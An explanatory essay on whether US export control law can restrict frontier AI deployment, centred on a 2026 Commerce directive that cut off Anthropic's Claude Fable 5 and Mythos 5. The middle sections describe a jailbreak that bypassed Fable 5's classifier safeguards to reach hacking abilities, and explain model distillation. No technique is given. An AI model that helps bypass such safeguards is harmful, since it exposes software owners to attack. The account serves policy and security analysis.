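# Can export control law be used to restrict the deployment of frontier AI models?

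## What does export control law control, and how does an AI model reach its users?

Export control law governs what may leave a country and who abroad may have it. Most of it concerns trade in sensitive goods such as machine tools, chemicals, jet engines and computer chips. A company that wants to sell a controlled item to a foreign buyer applies for a license, and the government grants it, refuses it or attaches conditions. US rules also cover software and technical knowledge, which can leave the country in an email, and they apply to artificial intelligence through this coverage. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, cut off foreign users of two models already on sale. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

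Judging a move like that requires knowing which items and movements the rules cover, and what is sent to whom when people use a model.

### Items and movements

The governing statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, Congress told the President to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to carry out the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does the daily work of writing and enforcing the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

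*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes two related regimes with different purposes. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department licenses weapons and other defense articles. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, the Treasury Department restricts dealings with particular countries, companies and people, whatever the goods.

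BIS has authority over items that are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies this term to every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is located, and some foreign-made goods. These foreign-made goods include those that contain more than a set share of controlled US content and those that foreign factories make with specified US technology or equipment. The set share is usually 25 percent by value, but it is 10 percent for the most heavily restricted countries and zero for certain sensitive items.

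An item can be a physical good, a piece of software or "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Purely civilian items count too, as BIS confirms in a passage of the regulations reproduced on the site CustomsMobile. A pencil in Ohio is therefore subject to the EAR, but nobody needs a license to mail it to Canada. Being subject to the EAR means only that BIS could require a license, and other parts of the rules determine whether it does.

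BIS does not regulate items that another agency exclusively controls, the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, or published information and software. Information and software count as published when they are available to the public without restrictions on sharing them further, and posting them on an open website is enough. Encryption software is a partial exception, left over from disputes over encryption in the 1990s.

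The rules cover three kinds of movement. If a firm in Texas ships a server to Germany, that is an export. If the German buyer sends the server on to Turkey, that is a reexport. If the Turkish buyer sells it to the factory next door, that is an in-country transfer, which covers any change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Sending software over a network counts the same way as shipping goods. BIS also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee.

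### When an item needs a license

The best-known trigger for a license requirement is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3D991, which covers certain chip-design software and where the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. An entry describes the item in technical terms and gives the reasons for controlling it. The exporter uses those reasons and the country of destination to determine whether it needs a license. Items that no entry describes fall into a residual class called EAR99, which covers most of the world's trade in ordinary goods, and that trade takes place without licenses.

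In January 2025 BIS added ECCN 4E091 to the list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. BIS never enforced the rule, announced in May 2025 that it would drop it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That left model weights without an entry of their own.

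But an item can need a license without being on the list. Part 744 of the EAR contains the end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy* reproduces the headings, which include nuclear uses, rockets, chemical and biological weapons, and naval reactors. These controls can apply to a laptop or a spreadsheet program as well as to a listed machine tool.

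The most relevant rule here is section 744.22, on military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* prohibits anyone from knowingly sending an item subject to the EAR to a "military-intelligence end user" of certain countries without a license. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few under heavier restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The named organizations include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A "military-intelligence end use" means only developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the US weapons list, or closely related items, in support of such an organization. BIS reviews license applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

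### What a license application involves

An exporter files its application online. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* requires it to disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. An exporter unsure how to classify its product can ask BIS, which is supposed to answer within 14 days. It can also request an advisory opinion on what the rules mean, which BIS is supposed to provide within 30 days. Applications stay confidential unless the department's leadership approves disclosure.

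BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the timetable. BIS has nine days to approve the application, return it, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a missing reply as no objection. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of interagency committees and can reach the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for US officials to check on the buyer abroad. A notice of intent to deny gives the legal basis and, as far as secrecy allows, the reasons. The applicant then has 20 days to respond and, after a final denial, 45 days to appeal.

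Whether BIS grants a license depends largely on the review policy it sets for that class of cases. In January 2026, for example, BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, subject to security requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

An export license covers particular items, end uses and parties. That works well for a chip factory with forty customers. A company that offers a chatbot to anyone with an email address can't list its customers in advance, so a license requirement works much more like a ban until BIS agrees to a broader form of permission.

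### Is-informed letters

End-use controls mostly depend on what the exporter knows, so a seller with no idea that a distributor works for an army has not broken the rule. BIS closes this gap with what trade lawyers call is-informed letters. When BIS (2008) amended several of the end-use sections, it explained that each contains a paragraph on what people must do once BIS has informed them that a transaction falls under the prohibition. Under section 744.22, BIS can send a letter when it judges that there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence user or use. The company then needs a license for the transactions the letter describes.

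The instrument is private and takes effect at once, with no public comment period, and it can cover an item that needed no license the day before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes its fairly regular use to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often ahead of a broader public rule. In 2022, for example, chip companies received letters before the sweeping China rule of October 7 (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

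Two cases from 2025 show how differently the letters can turn out. In April, Nvidia and AMD disclosed new license requirements on AI chips for China and other countries under US arms embargoes, as Miller & Chevalier (2025) reported. The requirements covered Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market after earlier controls shut out the company's better ones. In late May, BIS wrote to makers of chip-design software. According to company filings quoted by Kirkland & Ellis (2025), Cadence now needed a license for software and technology under 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the deal was in China, because BIS saw an unacceptable risk of military use. About five weeks later, on July 2, after the US and China had agreed to ease their export curbs, BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens that they could disregard the new requirements, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

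The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was a letter of this kind. Earlier letters had typically named a product and a country or a set of buyers, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this one covered every foreign person in the world.

### Penalties

Companies obey these letters quickly because of the penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, willfully violating the rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty, which does not require willfulness, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a flat sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

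The statute sets the flat sum at $300,000, which is $374,474 when adjusted for inflation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The adjusted figure dates from January 2025 but still applies. A government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price data, and Baker McKenzie explains that agencies had no basis for a 2026 adjustment without it.

For expensive hardware, the second measure gives the larger maximum. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told a congressional committee that its $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, was the statutory maximum, which implies sales of about $126 million. Cadence paid $95 million over exports to companies on the Entity List, the department's list of restricted foreign organizations. The flat sum would matter more for a cheap subscription. If each foreign user counted as one violation, a provider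 with a thousand foreign users would face a maximum penalty of about $374 million. No court has decided whether violations are counted this way.

BIS can also take away a company's export privileges through a denial order, which bars the company from any transaction subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from taking part in one with it. In urgent cases the bureau can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing the company. In November 2025 the Office of Congressman Keith Self announced a bill to raise the maximum civil fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) still described legislation to increase fines as pending in September 2026.

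### Four ways a model is deployed

A trained model is mostly its weights, a very large file. Running it takes some code and a lot of computing power, usually in a data center. Deployment means making the model available for use. Companies do that in four ways, which differ in what the company gives to others.

Most people use frontier models through hosted access. They type a request into a website or app, or their own software sends it through an API, a channel for requests between programs. The model computes an answer on the provider's servers, which send it back to the user. The weights and code stay on those servers. Anyone with an account can use the service from any country where the provider offers it. The provider can usually see roughly where a request comes from but generally can't tell the user's nationality.

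A developer can instead post the model's weights for anyone to download, copy and run on their own machines. Each user then has the whole model, and the developer can't take it back or monitor what people do with it. Models distributed this way are called open-weight models.

A developer can also work with a cloud partner, placing a copy of the weights in the data centers of a large cloud company that sells hosted access to its own customers. Those customers receive only answers, but the cloud company holds a complete copy of the model, possibly in another country. Sending the weights across the border looks like an ordinary export, except that BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology or software under end-to-end encryption as an export. To qualify, the weights must not be intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and no third party may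 receive the means of decryption. Whether a partner that runs the model can meet the last condition depends on who holds the decryption keys.

The fourth and least visible route is internal use. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, often before anyone outside has access. Nothing need leave the building, but the staff of a US laboratory include many foreign nationals. Some employees only send requests and read answers, much as customers do, while others work directly with the weights, source code and training methods. For the second group, the classification of the weights matters because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights are files of learned numbers and don't clearly fit any of these categories. BIS treated them as technology when it created entry 4E091 (the E stands for technology),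 but that entry no longer exists.

| Route | What moves | To whom | Legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Requests and answers; the weights stay put | Anyone with an account | Is using a model on someone else's server an export of anything? |
| Released weights | A full copy of the model | Anyone who downloads it | Does open posting make the weights "published" and so put them outside the EAR? |
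| Cloud partners | A full copy, perhaps encrypted and perhaps across a border | The cloud company; its customers get only answers | Who has received the model, and does encryption take the transfer out of the rules? |
| Internal use | Answers for most staff; weights and code for some | Employees, including foreign nationals | Is a foreign employee's access a deemed export, and of what? |

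## What happened when the US government used export controls on a deployed model?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations in a program named Project Glasswing, which use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software.

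Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. It set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would unlock only harmless tasks. But a bad enough jailbreak could give anyone with an account the hacking skills of Mythos 5. The two sides mainly dispute whether the jailbreak that started this affair came anywhere near that.

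### Before the letter

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic was fighting the label in court. There was also friction over who could use an earlier Mythos model, released in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was already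 pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The launch did not surprise the government, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company gave notice of the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person, also close to Anthropic, told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by Dawn, 2026).

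Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

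Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government called to say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The models were still up when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had switched both off by about 10 p.m. Some later summaries, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), mistakenly say that the letter set the 90-minute deadline, but it allowed no grace period.

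### The terms of the letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter was private, so for several days outsiders had only Anthropic's summary of it. On June 15, Rozenshtein correctly guessed that Commerce had used an is-informed letter, though he could not tell which powers it invoked (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A US official had confirmed the letter by June 13 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published it on June 16, so the commentators who wrote that no written order existed were wrong.

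News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", which BIS issues on a specific application, before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it covered foreign persons inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

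Anthropic and most news reports said the order covered "foreign nationals", which is a little too broad, since foreign citizens with green cards are not foreign persons.

The letter made no exception for allies, so the same restrictions applied to Canada and Japan as to China. Because Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, the new restriction mostly affected people in friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States.

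Lutnick cited the military-intelligence rule in section 744.22 and a provision of ECRA on emerging technologies as grounds for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be true, because he named the kind of risk that the rule requires but offered no facts to show that it existed. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, pointed out.

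Anthropic could apply for a license through BIS's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

### Why Americans lost access too

Those terms did not bar US citizens in the United States from using Fable 5, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

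Anthropic could easily have blocked foreign internet addresses, but that would not have satisfied the letter, which also covered foreign persons inside the United States. A Brazilian student in Boston is a foreign person, and her requests look much like her American roommate's. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have had to check the immigration status of its users, who by its own description numbered in the hundreds of millions. Business accounts make this harder, since a corporate customer passes access on to employees whom Anthropic may never deal with directly. On June 23, one such customer, with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

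Mayer Brown reports that the company said it could not block only foreign persons on short notice. That leaves open whether it could have done so with a month's warning. An order limited to a few countries would have been far easier to obey.

The letter also affected Anthropic's own employees. Many are foreign-born, and some of those needed the models for their work. Rozenshtein noted that a control on foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

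### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a June 13 post on X (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking skills of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and Commerce acted "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass that makes a cyberweapon usable can hardly be minor. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and was now putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence,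 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that gets a particular kind of answer out of the model. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. According to Anthropic, the narrow jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

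After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

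Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the Amazon report during the dispute. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behavior documented in the report was ordinary defensive work, that it should never have triggered an export control, and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and spent years renegotiating international controls on hacking software. However, this is one expert's assessment, and Anthropic chose her and gave her the report.

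More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. According to Moussouris, her co-signers had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence about the models in general than about this jailbreak. CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the signers described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with the other models they use every day. That assessment helped Anthropic's case, but it is in tension with the company's own claim that Mythos 5 is better than every other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

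The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers obtained. The company named the models it tested, and its results agree with Moussouris's reading. Officials made their case in posts and anonymous briefings, without technical findings. But they were worried about more than that one report. If researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards within days, foreign intelligence services could presumably do so too, and might go further. Anthropic partly conceded this, writing that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It was relying on such attacks to require substantial resources, and on monitoring to catch them quickly. So the disagreement was partly about how much remaining risk a company may accept on the public's behalf, which retesting a single jailbreak can't settle.

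The jailbreak also can't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. For that model, the more natural worry was who the partners were. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and feared the group might copy its abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

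Accounts of Friday differ on whether Anthropic "refused" to act. Officials described hours of requests that the company brushed off, while Anthropic's side described an ultimatum with no explanation. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic argued because it thought the flaw was trivial, and officials who thought it was serious took the argument as a refusal.

Sacks denied that the controls were linked to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

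Officials also differed on what would end the controls, and Anthropic could act on only one of their two conditions. Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

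### Negotiation and the June 26 letter

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

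That same day, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had first sought a voluntary fix, and what would have to happen before it lifted the requirement.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex named the partners, more than 100 US institutions including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to these organizations, their foreign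 employees or its own foreign employees. This was formally an exemption, so BIS did not have to rule on a license application. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards, while the version built for the public still required a license. The order of release makes more sense if Commerce cared mainly about who the users were, since it could check a hundred named institutions but not the public. Foreign members of Project Glasswing still had no access, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore it. OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day.

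### The June 30 letter and the return of the models

Four days later Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models. "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," he wrote on X, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote in his third letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

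The detailed terms remain undisclosed. Anthropic published its own, longer list, in which it promised to give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notify them promptly of serious jailbreaks. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary, industry-wide security standard. The company said the list mixed existing work with new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell which promises Commerce demanded.

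The visible change to Fable 5 was a new classifier, which by Anthropic's measurement blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view fairly, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the first letter.

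Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Neither the government nor Anthropic had such a scale on June 12. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's retests are right, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure.

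Fable 5 came back online worldwide on July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It had been offline for 18 days, by Spencer Fane's count. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that the June 12 directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Under the June 30 letter, Commerce may reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Commerce set no criteria for deciding when either has happened, and it did not promise the company notice or a hearing beforehand.

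## Is using a model over the internet an export?

The June 2026 directive did not explain whether a foreign customer who asks Fable 5 or Mythos 5 a question receives an export. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the directive covered sending or taking the models out of the United States. It is unclear whether that includes remote use by people who never receive the weights. Anthropic acted as if it did, as one would expect of a company that faced criminal penalties for guessing wrong. But if using a hosted model is not an export, the directive did not legally restrict access for most of the people who lost it that night.

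### The definitions

ECRA's definition of "export", in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, "includes" shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner, as well as deemed exports. The same section defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

BIS's own definition of export, in *§ 734.13 Export*, is close to the statute's but differs in two ways that matter here. BIS wrote that export "means" the things on its list, whereas Congress wrote "includes". BIS also expressly excluded object code from deemed exports, while Congress did not mention object code.

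The statute's list of exports follows the word "includes," which leaves room for additions, while the list in the regulations follows "means," so it is normally complete. BIS explains in the introduction to this part of the regulations that the part defines only how much of its legal authority BIS has used, not how far that authority extends. So Commerce can argue that Congress left it room to treat remote use as an export. It is much harder to argue that the current regulations already do so, and an agency has to follow its regulations until it amends them.

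The other key word is "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either to a foreign person in speech or writing. Letting a Canadian engineer study the design drawings of a controlled pump is a release, but letting her watch the pump run probably isn't. The University of Pittsburgh likewise tells its researchers that a foreign person on campus may operate a controlled machine without a license, but may need one to receive the technology behind it.

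### One prompt and one reply

Suppose an accountant in Lyon types a question to a model that runs on servers in Virginia. Her question enters the United States, and BIS has no rules on imports. Nothing leaves the building while the servers compute an answer. The servers then send the answer, a few hundred words of text, to France.

The first thing that might count as exported is the model, but its weights and code are still in Virginia, and the accountant has seen neither. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable letter calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology.

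The second is the service, meaning the use of the model. BIS mostly regulates things and information. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that produced the current definitions of export and release, BIS explained that the EAR "do not control services as such", with exceptions for Americans who help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, and for servicing an item involved in a violation.

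The third possible export is the model's reply, which does leave the country. If the reply explained how to make a controlled item, it could be an export of technology. Advice on French payroll tax is not technology as the regulations define it, and BIS does not regulate information outside that definition. Controlling replies would also rest on a different theory from the letter's, which required a license for the models and did not mention particular answers.

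Giving a customer an account might also count as an export. Under the 2016 rule, giving someone a password is treated like handing over the technology if the giver knows that doing so will lead to an unlicensed release. An API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, looks a lot like a password. But BIS was concerned with passwords and decryption keys that unlock encrypted technology or software, and an API key only lets the customer send questions to the model, without giving access to the file of weights.

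### What BIS told the cloud industry

BIS has answered close relatives of this question three times, in advisory opinions that companies requested.

BIS first answered a question about renting out computing power over the internet in January 2009 (BIS, 2009). It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. Nor did the provider become an exporter if customers exported the data they produced on the rented machines.

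BIS added that a provider would be exporting any controlled software or non-public manuals it sent to customers. It also said a provider could still need a license if it knew its service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons, because the restriction on such help covers services too.

The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with the provider's staff. According to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), under this opinion the provider does not export the technology that customers keep on its network, so it needs no deemed-export licenses for foreign IT workers who can access that technology. This is of limited help to an AI developer, because the opinion was about customers' data, while the developer's foreign engineers work on its own technology. As of 2013, BIS was the only major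 US export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013).

*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest match to using a model over the internet. In it, BIS considered customers who use a finished program on the seller's server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. BIS concluded that there was "no export of software". Certain encryption programs need a license before a copy can be sent to some foreign governments, but BIS found no basis for requiring one if those governments used the programs on a server in the United States.

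A hosted model works the same way. Defenders of the June directive must therefore explain why a foreign ministry may run restricted encryption software on a Virginia server without a license, while the accountant in Lyon may not ask a chatbot about payroll tax.

BIS may have been wrong in 2014. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* argued at the time that someone who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home. If export controls exist to keep abilities away from certain people, it shouldn't matter where the program runs. But one practical difference favors BIS's line. A customer keeps a downloaded copy whatever the seller later decides, while a provider can end hosted access in an evening, as Anthropic did on June 12.

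The 2016 rule made part of this thinking binding. BIS revised the definition of release so that an inspection counts only if it actually reveals technology or source code. BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Three commenters worried that the wording did not make this explicit enough, and BIS replied that the intent was clear.

The trade lawyer Scott Wise writes that cloud companies have built their compliance operations on this for nearly two decades. The three opinions were on the bureau's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, before the Fable letter, and Mayer Brown found them still posted at the end of June.

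BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions do not fully protect AI companies. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. It was answering a 2008 inquiry about a provider that could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI company builds the program, can usually read the prompts, and supplies the model that writes the answers. These differences weaken the 2009 opinion as a precedent for AI, but not the 2014 opinion, where the seller's own program did the work. However, BIS also remarked in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context" without saying when, and a government lawyer would start with that remark.

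### Distillation

The best argument for treating access as an export is that people can copy a model by questioning it. In distillation, someone sends a trained model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, which picks up many of the first one's abilities. Someone abroad can do this without obtaining the original weights. If a frontier model is dangerous because of its abilities, then keeping its weights in the United States protects less than it seems to.

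Anthropic would find this hard to dismiss on the facts because, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the company has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted its models' capabilities by systematically querying them.

The argument also has some support in the legal text. Written exchanges of technology are releases, and technology includes information necessary to develop an item. Ten million well-chosen answers are information, and a laboratory can use them to develop a model. But "necessary" is a hard standard to meet, and the EAR's own term, "required", is no easier. A laboratory that could have used another model's answers could fairly claim that it did not need these.

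More basically, the argument does not cover ordinary customers. Distillation takes a huge number of queries, and the accountant in Lyon has sent only one. She could in principle start distilling tomorrow, but BIS decided in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release.

The Harvard Law Review essay also compares access to a model with access to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult, yet BIS exempts object code from the deemed export rule. The essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled.

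The comparison is good, but the exemption applies only inside the United States. Sending object code to France is an ordinary export because the French customer receives a copy of the program, however hard it would be to decompile. The accountant receives only her answer, so the comparison still works in her case.

BIS exempts object code no matter how easy it is to decompile, so the exemption gives no basis for treating distillation differently on the grounds, as a supporter of controls might argue, that it is now easier than decompiling ever was. Decompiling also brings an engineer closer to the original source code, whereas distillation produces a different model with different weights that behaves somewhat like the original.

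I think a narrower version of the distillation argument, based on the 2016 rule, holds up better. BIS considered a hacker who uses a password to take controlled technology from a company's database. The hacker causes the release and needs the license, and the company is responsible only if it conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. By analogy, a laboratory that distills a model would be making the unlicensed release, if there was a release at all. A provider that kept serving an account it had good reason to think belonged to such a laboratory would also risk liability. This argument could support an order to cut off suspected distillers, but it does not come close to supporting a license requirement for every foreign person.

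### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is working on a bill that would settle much of this, though its sponsors were mainly concerned with chips. Since 2022 BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can often rent the same chips in a data center outside China. According to IAPS, reports suggest that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100s, which would raise its total advanced computing power by about 60 percent.

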